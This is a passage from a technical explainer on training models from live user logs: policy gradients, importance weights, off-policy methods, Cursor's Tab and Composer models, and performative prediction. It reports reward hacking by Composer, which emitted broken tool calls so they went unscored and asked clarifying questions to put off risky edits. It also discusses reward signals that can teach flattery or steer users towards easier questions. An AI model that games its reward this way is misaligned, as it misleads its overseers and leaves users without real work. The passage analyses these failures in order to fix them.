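Accepted-only training ignores the 480 rejected answers. In a policy gradient with a baseline of 0.52, a rejected B lowers s by 0.36, slightly more than the 0.34 by which an accepted B raises it. On a fresh log, the baseline changes the precision of the gradient estimate but not its expected value. It also changes the effect of further training steps on the same log.

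After the first step, the log no longer contains samples from the model being trained. Suppose training has raised the probability of B to 0.46. B also makes up 46% of the accepted answers in the old log, so without a baseline the score terms cancel and the update is zero. The true gradient is 0.4 × 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.099, which is higher than at the start. With a baseline of 0.52, the update from the old log is 0.084 at every value of π(B), even at 0.99, where the true gradient has fallen to 0.004. This does little harm in the example, because B is the better answer. But if B's advantage in the log were luck, training would still push B's probability towards 1, and in a neural network it would also change the probabilities of other answers that depend on the same parameters.

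After one policy-gradient step, a company can either deploy the new model and collect a new log, or correct the old log with importance weights. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) chose new logs for Cursor because the policy gradient formula only works on samples from the policy being optimised.

Training on fresh samples does not guarantee a good result either. Williams reports that reward-inaction with two actions always settles on one of them, sometimes the worse one, even though its average update favours the better one. This happens because of chance variation between finite logs, which also makes repeated refitting lose outputs.

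### A target or a score

Some log records contain a target output. For example, if a user deletes the model's formula and types the menu command instead, the record contains the output the model should have given, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. Other records contain only a score for the model's output. If a user rejects reply A, the record shows that A was unsatisfactory but not which other reply would have been better. The update lowers A's probability and raises the total probability of the other replies, whether or not they are good.

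The model can therefore learn from scores only about outputs that it already samples now and then. As Davis and Recht point out, if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the policy gradient will help. Training on targets doesn't have this limit, because a target can be something the model would never have written.

The model's outputs also have more influence over training when the records are scores than when they are handwritten corrections. A correction stays the same whatever the model's next version does, and the model can fit it better only by producing something closer to it. A score depends on the output, so training reinforces whatever raises the score, including features unrelated to quality and, over longer horizons, possibly features that change later data.

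In accepted-only fine-tuning, the training targets are answers that the model wrote and users only found good enough. Its gradient is the policy gradient rescaled, so the first step favours the same outputs under both updates. If users click "accept" on flattering answers more often, accepted-only fine-tuning teaches flattery as surely as a policy gradient does, and choosing it because it is "supervised" does not protect a company from this.

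A maximum-likelihood objective can learn from wrong answers as well as right ones. *NFT* (2025), on training models for maths, does this by constructing an implicit policy to model the wrong answers.

### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor's posts give an unusually concrete account of policy gradients on live logs. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the user can accept it by pressing Tab.

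Cursor wanted fewer bad suggestions, which meant training the model to make no suggestion when it could not know what the user would do. One option was a separate filter. Jain cites an analysis of the rival product GitHub Copilot, which found a small statistical model with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the Tab model itself, with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

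0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it beats silence when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Here negative feedback changes the direction of training as well as its precision. If rejected suggestions scored 0, like silence, even a suggestion with a 1% chance of acceptance would be worth showing. Fine-tuning only on accepted suggestions would make this problem worse. Users can't accept silence, so it would never appear in the training set, and the model would learn to suggest something every time.

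Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the two versions served similar traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw many fewer unwanted ones, as the reward was designed to encourage.

Developers also have to choose what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source reproduction of the Tab loop that logs a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A user who looks away for that long is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion.

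### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding model for longer tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor first trained it in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than a user, and that training on real users avoids the errors introduced by simulating them. In each round of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs its test suites and deploys the updated model if nothing has become significantly worse.

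The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning the model in training is the one that produced the log. Jackson and colleagues report that even then the signal is noisy and needs large batches. The spreadsheet example suggests why. If users accepted A 50% of the time and B 51%, the company would need about 48,000 answers to that question before the gradient was twice its standard error. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps, as in the calculation with the old log and the baseline.

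Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which serves different versions to different users at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

An A/B test separates the effect of the new version from changes in users or their work that affect both groups. However, these figures come from the company's own post, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two also measure much the same things that the rewards are meant to capture, so they are better evidence that training increased the reward than that programmers ended up with better software.

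### Outputs that avoid being scored

The derivation assumes that every output the model samples receives a reward. Cursor's original pipeline violated this assumption by discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Training then made invalid calls more common on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, because an invalid call never received a negative reward.

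A small calculation shows how this happens. On some hard task, the model makes a proper attempt half the time and emits a broken call the other half. Attempts succeed 20% of the time and score +1 for success and −1 for failure, so their average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The score term on the attempt's logit is 0.5 when the model attempts the task and −0.5 when it emits a broken call. Averaged over everything the model produced, the gradient on the attempt's logit is:

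| Treatment | From attempts | From broken calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, broken calls discarded | 0.5 × (−0.6) × 0.5 = −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Policy gradient, broken calls score −1 | −0.15 | 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Accepted-only fine-tuning | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |

If training discards broken calls, every step makes attempts rarer, even though only attempts can succeed. This requires no planning by the model. It emits some broken calls by accident, attempts on hard tasks lose probability on average, and the broken calls gain that probability. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples, which corresponds to the middle row.

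Fine-tuning only on accepted outputs shifts probability from outputs that never enter the training set to those that do, so being left out of the log gives an output no advantage. The same property would prevent Tab from learning to make no suggestion. An unscored output should lose probability if it was a way of avoiding the task but not if it was the right thing to do, and a missing score doesn't distinguish these cases.

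A baseline makes discarding more harmful on some tasks. Dropping a record has the same effect on the gradient as giving that output a reward equal to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average reward over all tasks, and attempts succeed 80% of the time overall, for an average of 0.6. A discarded call then counts as an output with reward 0.6, and the gradient on the attempt's logit in the example doubles to −0.30. Training now makes broken calls more likely on every task where an attempt has less than an 80% chance of success. The proof that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient requires the score terms of all sampled outputs, so it doesn't apply when the pipeline discards some of them.

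The success rate in the log can also rise while the model gets worse. For example, if a model attempts 100 tasks, half with a 90% chance of success and half with a 20% chance, it solves 55 on average. If training has taught it to break its calls on the hard half, it solves only 45 on average, but the success rate in the log rises from 55% to 90% because the pipeline keeps only the records of the 50 easy tasks.

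Jackson and colleagues argue that exploiting the reward is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their tasks done and each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. That holds when the failure reaches someone who can act on it. If the pipeline discards the record of a broken call, the user's annoyance has no effect on training.

Composer's other exploit was harder to rule out with a simple penalty. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose points for bad code if it made no edits. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. According to the post, this happened because a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive never reversed, and editing rates would have fallen sharply without a fix. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

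Scoring every question −1 would stop the evasion but would also teach the model to guess when a request is ambiguous. The company could instead follow Tab's reward, leaving questions at 0 and setting the rewards for good and bad edits so that editing has a positive expected reward only above a chosen chance of success. It could also lengthen the credit window, so that a question gets some credit for the edit that follows it. If an immediate edit has a 20% chance of success, its expected reward at +1 or −1 is −0.6. If the user's reply raises the chance to 70%, asking first has an expected reward of +0.4. A question that only postpones the same bad edit has an expected reward of −0.6, the same as editing immediately.

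## Reusing older logs with importance weights

Cursor can collect a new log after every training step because its Tab model has heavy traffic and users react within seconds. A company with less traffic, or with a reward that takes days to arrive, has to take many steps on each log and may want to use last month's log as well. *Importance weighting* lets it do so by counting each record more if the model in training is more likely to produce that output than the model that produced the log, and less if it is less likely.

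### Deriving the weighted update

To write the average reward of the new policy π on an input x as an average over the log of π₀, multiply and divide each term by π₀(y|x):

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] · r(x,y) = E_π₀[ w r ]

Here w = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) is the output's importance weight. The same step turns the policy gradient into

∇J = E_π[ r ∇ log π ] = E_π₀[ w r ∇ log π ]

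and the training job estimates it from N old records:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over all the logs π₀ could have produced equals the true gradient. This holds if π₀ gives some probability to every output that π can produce and both models receive the same distribution of inputs. Subtracting a baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, because w ∇ log π averages to zero over those possible logs.

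Suppose training has changed the spreadsheet model's probability of giving A from 0.7 to 0.4 and of giving B from 0.3 to 0.6. The weights on the old log are 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 for A and 0.6/0.3 = 2.0 for B. The 280 accepted A answers now count as 160 and the 240 accepted B answers as 480, so the estimated acceptance rate is 640/1,000 = 0.64. This matches the new model's true acceptance rate, 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the company can calculate the estimate before showing the new model to anyone.

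The score terms are now 0.4 for B and −0.6 for A, so the weighted gradient on the log-odds of B is

(480 × 0.4 − 160 × 0.6) / 1,000 = +0.096

which again equals the true gradient. Accepted-only fine-tuning on the same log compares B's share of the accepted answers with the model's current probability and gives 0.46 − 0.60 = −0.14. The two updates had the same direction at the first step and now have opposite ones. The weighted update keeps raising B for as long as the model still gives A.

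Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) showed the same difference in a simulation in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, a paper on YouTube's video recommender. The simulation had ten items, with rewards from 1 for the first to 10 for the last, and the logging policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without importance weights, training converges to a policy that chooses each item in proportion to its reward times its logging frequency, so it chooses the best item 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst. With the weights, the policy learned to choose the best item.

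### The cost in noise

An accepted B with a weight of 2 stands in for two records, so an accidental click on it does twice the damage. The *effective sample size* measures how much a log loses this way:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single record dominates. For the spreadsheet log it is 1,000² / (700 × 0.33 + 300 × 4) ≈ 700, or 70% of the records. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models on outputs from slightly older versions, the weighted gradient is about as noisy as one computed from ESS fresh records if weights and gradients are only weakly correlated.

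A 30% loss is tolerable for a single choice. But if the model makes twenty such choices in a session and receives one reward at the end, the session's weight is the product of twenty ratios. The effective share is then 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so 100,000 old sessions are worth about 80 new ones. The new model would choose B twelve times in twenty on average. Only about 0.5% of the old sessions contain twelve or more Bs, but they carry about 60% of the total weight.

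A text is a long series of such choices, so the losses multiply. If training changes the model so little that each token reduces the effective sample size by 1%, a 500-token reply leaves about 0.7% of it. *TeamTR* (2026) measured the loss in a team of three language-model agents that solved competition maths problems and were updated one after another. The effective sample size fell to 42% of its original value after the first agent's update and to 18% after the second, when the largest single weight was 312. TeamTR generates new outputs after each update instead of reweighting old ones.

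### Capping the weights

The oldest remedy is to clip the weights, replacing w with min(w, M) for some cap M. Clipping limits how much any record can contribute, but it biases the estimate against outputs that the new model favours far more than the old one did. In the spreadsheet example, a cap of 1.5 lowers the estimated acceptance rate from 0.64 to 0.52, which is the old model's rate, so the estimate shows no improvement. The same cap halves the gradient without a baseline to 0.048, and training stops when B's probability reaches 0.9. With a cap of 1, it stops at 0.6. Subtracting a baseline of 0.52 helps because rejected answers then contribute to the gradient. With a cap of 1, the update at 0.6 becomes +0.062, which is too small but in the right direction.

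Swaminathan and Joachims pointed out that capping the weights is not enough, because the estimate is much noisier for some candidate policies than for others. A training job that picks the policy with the best estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. Their method, POEM, subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each estimate, which favours policies close to the logging policy unless the log contains good evidence for a different one.

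They tested this on labelling tasks by hiding the correct labels and revealing only how many labels in each logged prediction were wrong. On one set of documents, the logging policy averaged 3.4 wrong labels. Training with capped weights reduced this to 2.8, and the penalty reduced it to 2.2. A model trained on the correct labels averaged 1.2, so training on the log achieved only part of the improvement from supervised training. On another dataset the penalty made almost no difference (0.918 with it, 0.921 without), although POEM, which uses the penalty, was significantly better on all four datasets.

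### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The weights average 1 in expectation, but not in every log. If the spreadsheet log contained 320 B answers instead of 300, with the usual acceptance rates, the weighted estimate would be 0.667, against a true value of 0.64. *Self-normalising* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N and gives 0.649. Over many logs, the unnormalised estimate has 2.8 times the variance of an estimate from a fresh log of the same size, and the self-normalised estimate has 1.3 times. Self-normalising adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

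With positive rewards and a flexible model, training can also raise the raw estimate by making all the logged outputs more probable at once, whether or not users liked them much. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) calls this *propensity overfitting* and credits self-normalising with solving it. Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights, so the estimate doesn't rise when all the weights grow together.

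The division is awkward when gradient steps use small batches, because in a batch of one record the weight is divided by itself and cancels out. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on earlier proofs that subtracting a suitable constant from every reward has an equivalent effect. The subtraction works with batches of any size. The paper also derives a formula for the constant that minimises the variance of the gradient.

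### Weighting each token separately

Most language-model training avoids the long product by giving each token its own ratio, the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, both given the preceding text. This ratio corrects for the change in the token's own probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it, as *REVO* (2026) notes. Suppose the old model opened 10% of its answers with a menu command and the new model opens 50% that way. The tokens after the command should count five times as much, because the new model will reach them five times as often. But their own ratios are near 1 if the model has changed only its opening.

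GRPO and the older method PPO also clip the per-token ratio, usually within a fixed range around 1. Once a rewarded token's ratio passes the top of the range, its gradient becomes zero. This keeps old data from pushing the token's probability up further, but it also removes the token from the update.

A later method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole text, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which normalises for length. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *VESPO* that texts of different lengths can then receive the same weight. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the geometric mean is 1.01 for any text, but the true weight is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens.

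### Collecting new outputs when the old ones wear out

A company can also use the effective sample size to decide when to stop reusing a log. It can compute this number every few steps from probabilities that the training job already needs, and collect a new log when the number falls below a chosen share of the log's size. Collecting a new log resets all weights to 1 and adds no bias, but takes time and user traffic.

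Some methods train on a mix of new and reused outputs. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) generates only part of each batch and fills the rest with stored recent outputs, using clipped importance ratios. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) replaces groups of new answers that give no useful signal with good groups from recent steps. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), this replacement method matched methods that generate extra answers while using about 30% of their generation budget.

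The survey describes two safeguards for such stores: a maximum age for logs and a limit on how much the model has measurably changed since they were recorded. The second suits deployment logs better, because a month-old log still has weights near 1 if the model has barely changed, while a few hours of heavy training can make a new log useless.

A simpler fix gives up part of the correction. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) reuses an older correct answer but divides by its probability under the latest deployed version instead of the version that produced it. The ratios stay moderate because the training job treats the old answer as if the latest version had produced it. For the spreadsheet model, this would bring back the mistake that the weights were meant to remove, because A's influence would again depend on how often the first model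 produced it.

### Experiments on language models

Shen and colleagues replaced the hard cap with a smooth function of the whole-text weight W. The new weight is W²e^(3(1−W)) for outputs with above-average reward and W³e^(2(1−W)) for outputs with below-average reward. Both equal 1 at W = 1 and approach zero as W becomes very large, so no old output can dominate a training step.

They tested the method on maths problems with an automatic checker. In each cycle the model wrote a large batch of answers, and the training job split the batch into parts and took one step on each, so that with 64 parts the last answers came from a model 63 steps old. Average accuracy on four test sets, for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, was:

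| Steps per batch | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VESPO | 70.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| GSPO (geometric mean, clipped) | 59.9% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| GRPO (per token, clipped) | 54.0% | 57.0% | 51.1% | 52.4% | 48.6% |
| SAPO (per token, smooth) | 65.2% | 51.7% | 50.5% | 20.9% | 16.5% |

The advantage was smaller elsewhere, and on an 8-billion-parameter model VESPO and SAPO tied at 60.9%. The table reports each method's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show any collapse that came later.

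VESPO is stable more because it keeps the model near its data than because it corrects for the difference between them. In the spreadsheet example, an accepted B has a true weight of 2.0 but VESPO gives it 0.20, while an accepted A has a true weight of 0.57 and VESPO gives it 1.18. With the log's average of 0.52 as the baseline, the update on B is −0.04, so training pulls the model back towards the old policy, as accepted-only fine-tuning does. This is sensible when the next batch of answers is minutes away, but it makes VESPO unsuitable for a company that wants as much improvement as possible from last month's log.

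*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) describes P3O, which measures the effective sample size as a share of the batch. It caps every per-token ratio at that share and adds a penalty, weighted by one minus the share, for moving away from the logging policy. On fresh data the cap is 1 and the penalty is zero. At a share of 70%, the cap is 0.7 and the penalty weight is 0.3. The method thus moves gradually between on-policy and off-policy training. Because the share averages over tokens, it can be close to 1 even when the product of the ratios over a whole text is already unusable.

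The clearest result for P3O came from a mismatch that many companies create even without old logs. To save time, serving software often runs a model at lower numerical precision than training does, which slightly changes the model's probabilities. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO and P3O both peaked at step 16, with rewards of about 0.54 and 0.55. GRPO then fell below 0.1 by step 27, while P3O stayed above 0.49 until step 35.

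On another model, GRPO's average reward over the last steps was 0.196, 0.467 or 0.514, depending on its clipping range, while P3O's was 0.510. P3O avoided the search for a good range but didn't beat GRPO with the best one. Each configuration was run only once, so small differences mean little.

### Missing probabilities and missing outputs

If the company did not record the probability of each output, the best fix is to recompute it from the old model's saved weights and sampling settings. YouTube could not do this because its logs mixed the choices of many recommenders, some of which Chen and colleagues did not control and some of which were deterministic. Instead, they trained a second output layer to predict which video the mixture would show a given user, and used the predicted probability as the denominator of the importance weight. They trained this layer on all the videos shown, including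 those nobody clicked, because training only on clicked videos would have modelled what users liked rather than what the old system showed them.

A wrongly recorded probability is harder to notice than a missing one. In another experiment, Fakoor and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature other than 1 while the software recorded the probabilities from before the temperature adjustment, so neither the ratios nor the effective sample size reflected the change in sampling. GRPO collapsed at temperatures 1.2 and 0.6, while P3O collapsed only at 0.6.

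In the spreadsheet example, if the software samples at a temperature of 0.5, B makes up 16% of the log instead of 30%. Weights computed from the recorded probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 then give an estimated acceptance rate of 0.44 for the new model instead of 0.64. The error can be detected from the average weight, which is 0.79 when it should be close to 1.

Weights cannot help with outputs that the logging policy could never produce. Suppose 95% of users would accept a third answer C, a keyboard shortcut, but the old model never gave it. A model that gives C half the time, B 30% and A 20% would have an acceptance rate of 0.80, but the estimate from the old log would be 0.32 because no record contains C. Such gaps are routine when software discards improbable tokens. Swaminathan and Joachims note that learning from such a logging policy can stay suboptimal even with an infinite log.

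The reward scale determines how training treats outputs missing from the log. With 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, a missing output counts as a rejection, so the estimate is too low and training favours logged outputs. If the same feedback is recorded as 0 for accepted and −1 for rejected, a model that avoids every logged output gets a perfect score of 0. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore shift the scale so that the worst possible feedback is zero. Only some randomness in the old model really solves the problem of missing outputs. When they made the logging policy increasingly deterministic, their method, POEM, kept improving on it as long as a little randomness remained, but eventually only reproduced the policy's most likely predictions.

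### Experiments on recommenders

YouTube trained a recommendation model on logs several hours old, with rewards summed over the following 4 to 10 hours. Chen and colleagues weighted each recommendation by its own importance ratio and ignored the ratios of later ones, which reduced noise but added some bias. In a live test, the weighted model went beyond the videos the old system recommended most nearly three times as often. Users watched 0.53% more videos, with no significant change in total watch time. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of greater enjoyment, though it would also fit users leaving videos sooner.

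Chen and colleagues got a larger gain from a further correction. YouTube shows many videos at once, but an update designed for choosing a single video concentrates on the best one. They added a factor that shrinks a video's update once the video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, and watch time rose by 0.85%. When they raised the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%, so the noise from large weights reduced how much users watched.

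Ignoring later ratios has a cost when a reward depends on later choices. If a recommender plays a song and the old model follows it with three poor ones, the first song's session reward is low, even if the new model would have followed it better. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, included up to ten ratios, for the current track and the ones after it. They trained on a public log of five billion interactions with a music service and estimated the average reward per session for each version:

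| Version | Estimated session reward |
|---|---|
| Old system (measured) | 0.586 |
| Fine-tuned to predict the next track | 0.605 |
| Fine-tuned on liked or fully heard tracks | 0.618 |
| Policy gradient, no weights | 0.613 |
| Policy gradient, 1 ratio | 0.625 |
| Policy gradient, 10 ratios | 0.631 |

Without weights, the policy gradient did worse than imitating the tracks that users liked. Using one probability ratio in the weights gave about two thirds of the gain from using ten, and using fifteen was slightly worse than using ten. The best cap on the weights was 0.5, whereas a choice that is equally likely under the old and new models has a weight of 1. With that cap, the weights can only reduce the influence of stretches of a session that the new model is less than half as likely to produce as the old one, so the useful part of the correction was modest.

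These figures are *doubly robust* estimates. A separate model predicts users' reactions, and the weights only correct its errors. The estimates are roughly unbiased if either the predictions or the logging probabilities are accurate, and here both came from the same log. The differences between versions are small, and nobody has tested them on live users.

### What the weights leave uncorrected

The probability of a session includes the user's messages as well as the model's outputs. Given the same conversation so far, users respond the same way whichever model wrote it, so the probabilities of their messages cancel in the ratio. The remaining ratios correct for every choice the model made within the session. The probability of the opening input also cancels, but only if both models receive the same mix of inputs. Chen and colleagues' full formula includes a factor for how often each policy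 leads users into each situation, which they dropped to reduce noise. A weight built from output probabilities therefore corrects for the choice of output given an input, and for the steps inside a session, but not for a change in which inputs arrive in later rounds.

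## Crediting an output for its effect on later inputs

The policy gradient and its importance-weighted version both hold the distribution of inputs fixed. If a user's next question depends on the model's last answer, the gradient of total reward includes another term that neither update computes.

### Two rounds with the same model

Suppose a company deploys a model with parameters θ for two rounds and does not retrain it in between, so outputs can affect later data only through the input channel. In round one, a user sends input x₁, the model answers y₁, and the answer earns reward r₁. In round two, the same user sends x₂, the model answers y₂, and that answer earns r₂. The user's behaviour enters through P(x₂|x₁,y₁), the probability of the next question given the previous exchange. The whole sequence has probability

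ρ(x₁) π(y₁|x₁) P(x₂|x₁,y₁) π(y₂|x₂)

Only the two π factors depend on θ, so the derivation for a single log carries over, with the whole sequence in place of one output:

∇E[r₁ + r₂] = E[ (r₁ + r₂) (∇ log π(y₁|x₁) + ∇ log π(y₂|x₂)) ]

Multiplying out gives four products. The product of r₁ with the score term of y₂ averages to zero, because the model samples y₂ after the user has already reacted to y₁, and the score terms of a model's own samples average to zero on any input. That leaves

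∇E[r₁ + r₂] = E[r₁ ∇ log π(y₁|x₁)] + E[r₂ ∇ log π(y₂|x₂)] + E[r₂ ∇ log π(y₁|x₁)]

A company that trains on each log with that log's own rewards computes only the first two expectations. The last one, the *influence term*, multiplies the reward of the second answer by the score term of the first. It raises the probability of answers after which users ask questions that the model handles well. To estimate it, the company needs a log that links each user's second record to the first, but not a model of user behaviour.

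In the spreadsheet example, suppose that users who receive answer A go on to ask easier questions and accept the next answer 90% of the time, while users who receive B ask harder ones and accept the next answer 30% of the time. Suppose also that s, the log-odds of B against A, has no effect on how the model answers those next questions. For 1,000 users, the linked log contains on average:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
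|---|---|---|
| Users who receive it | 700 | 300 |
| Users who accept it | 280 | 240 |
| Users who accept the next answer | 630 | 90 |
| Score term on s | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The per-round gradient is still +0.084. The influence term is (90 × 0.7 − 630 × 0.3) / 1,000 = −0.126. Their sum, the gradient of total reward, is −0.042, so training on total reward lowers the probability of B, while per-round training raises it.

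If per-round training continues until the model always gives B, acceptance of the spreadsheet answer rises from 52% to 80%, and acceptance of the next answer falls from 72% to 30%. Each user accepts 1.10 answers on average, down from 1.24. A model that always gave A would average 1.30 accepted answers per user. The second log shows the lower acceptance rate, but the log looks like one from a week in which users happened to ask hard questions.

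The larger total isn't necessarily better for users. They may ask harder questions after B because B worked and they now trust the assistant with more. The influence term would then teach the model to give the worse answer because it keeps users on easy questions.

### The credit window decides, not the loss

The sign changed because r₂ counted towards y₁. A policy gradient with a one-answer credit window still gives +0.084. Cross-entropy fine-tuning gives −0.042 if the company weights each first answer by r₁ + r₂. The average weight is then 1.3 for A and 1.1 for B, and fitting to convergence lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.27.

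A company can introduce such a weight unintentionally, with no reward in its training code. Suppose it keeps only the conversations in which the user accepted both answers, and fine-tunes on the first answers with the plain loss. If the two acceptances are independent given the first answer, the filter keeps 36% of the A conversations and 24% of the B conversations, and B's probability falls to 0.22. Selecting conversations from users who later renewed a subscription would also introduce such a weight.

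A pipeline described as reinforcement learning may or may not include the influence term, depending on how it defines states and episodes. The classical theory describes a *Markov decision process*, in which an action in one state earns a reward and affects which state comes next. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classical policy gradient theorem, which multiplies each action's score term by its advantage. The advantage is the expected sum of the action's own reward and all later ones, minus the average for that state. A reward t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. This formula includes the influence term if the states are a user's successive questions over months, but not if each episode ends with the conversation.

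The discount factor can also change the sign of the gradient. In the example, the gradient of discounted reward is 0.084 − 0.126γ, which is positive when γ is below two thirds and negative when it is above. Two companies with the same log and algorithm could therefore train the model in opposite directions because one discounts next week's rewards more heavily.

### Users who react to the model as a whole

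Linking each user's records captures only the influence of answers that the user received. People also hear about an assistant from colleagues or reviews. Suppose that each user's next question is easy with probability 1 − π(B), whichever answer that user got. The expected total is the same as before for every value of π(B), so the true gradient is still −0.042. But users now accept the next answer 72% of the time whether they received A or B, so the linked records give an influence term of zero and the update goes back to +0.084.

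The derivation is missing a term because P now depends on θ. The missing term is E[r₂ ∇ log P(x₂)], which has the score of the question in place of the score of the answer. Raising s lowers the share of easy questions at a rate of 0.21, and an easy question yields 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 more reward, so the term is again −0.21 × 0.6 = −0.126.

To calculate this, the company has to know how the mix of questions changes when the model changes. It cannot learn that from the log of a single version, however large the log is.

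### The performative gradient

Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction* for supervised models, where training minimises a loss ℓ(z;θ) on data points z instead of maximising a reward. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows when a company deploys a model with parameters θ. The loss that the company actually experiences is the *performative loss*:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(z;θ)], with z from D(θ)

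The parameters appear twice, in the loss and in the data. Ordinary training differentiates only the loss. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, differentiate both. If p(z;θ) is the probability density of the data, the product rule gives

∇L(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z;θ) p(z;θ) dz + ∫ ℓ(z;θ) ∇p(z;θ) dz

and the identity ∇p = p ∇ log p turns this into

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z;θ)] + E[ℓ(z;θ) ∇ log p(z;θ)]

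The expectation of ∇ℓ is the ordinary gradient, which a training job computes from the current log. The other expectation, the *shift term*, averages the loss on each data point times the direction that makes that point more probable. It has the same form as the term that reputation added to the two-round gradient, with a loss in place of the reward.

Izzo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. The loss is zθ, and the data follow a normal distribution with mean a₁θ + a₀. With a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5, the performative loss is

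L(θ) = θ(θ + 0.5) = θ² + 0.5θ

The ordinary gradient is the mean of the data, θ + 0.5. Adding the shift term, θ, gives the full gradient, 2θ + 0.5. *Repeated gradient descent* deploys the model, collects new data, takes one ordinary gradient step, and repeats. It stops when the ordinary gradient is zero, at θ = −0.5, where the loss is 0. The full gradient is zero at θ = −0.25, where the loss is −0.0625, the lowest possible.

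Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, repeated gradient descent comes close to the optimum after about seven steps. The ordinary gradient there is still about 0.25, so the parameter keeps moving, and each further step raises the loss until it returns to its starting value of 0. Retraining fully in each round does worse. At θ = 1 the data have mean 1.5, and the best parameter for that data is −1. At θ = −1 the mean is −0.5, and the best parameter is 1. The model therefore alternates between θ = 1 and θ = −1 forever, with losses of 1.5 and 0.5.

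The mistake is easier to see with prices. Suppose a shop sells 10 − θ units a day at price θ. If each update treats today's sales as fixed, a higher price always appears to bring in more money, so the updates raise the price until it reaches 10 and nobody buys. The best price is 5, which brings in 25 a day. In a simulation with five goods, Izzo and colleagues' method reached higher revenue than repeated gradient descent. In a simulated spam filter, whose spammers rewrote their emails in response, it lowered the performative loss by about 9%. In a regression example where the outcomes depended strongly on the model, the loss fell by more than a factor of ten. All these experiments used synthetic data, and the form of the reaction was known.

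### Stable and optimal models

A performatively stable model, such as the watch-time prediction that refitting no longer changes, has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. In Izzo and colleagues' example, θ = −0.5 is stable because deploying it produces data with mean zero, on which every parameter does equally well. The optimum, θ = −0.25, is not stable because deploying it produces data with mean 0.25, on which θ = −1 has a lower loss. A company that reached the optimum and kept retraining in the ordinary way would therefore move away from it.

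The same holds for the spreadsheet assistant with a one-answer window. Always giving B is stable and yields 1.10 accepted answers per user, but the optimal policy, always giving A, yields 1.30. Once the assistant always gives B, retraining changes nothing and the metrics are flat, which a company could easily mistake for success.

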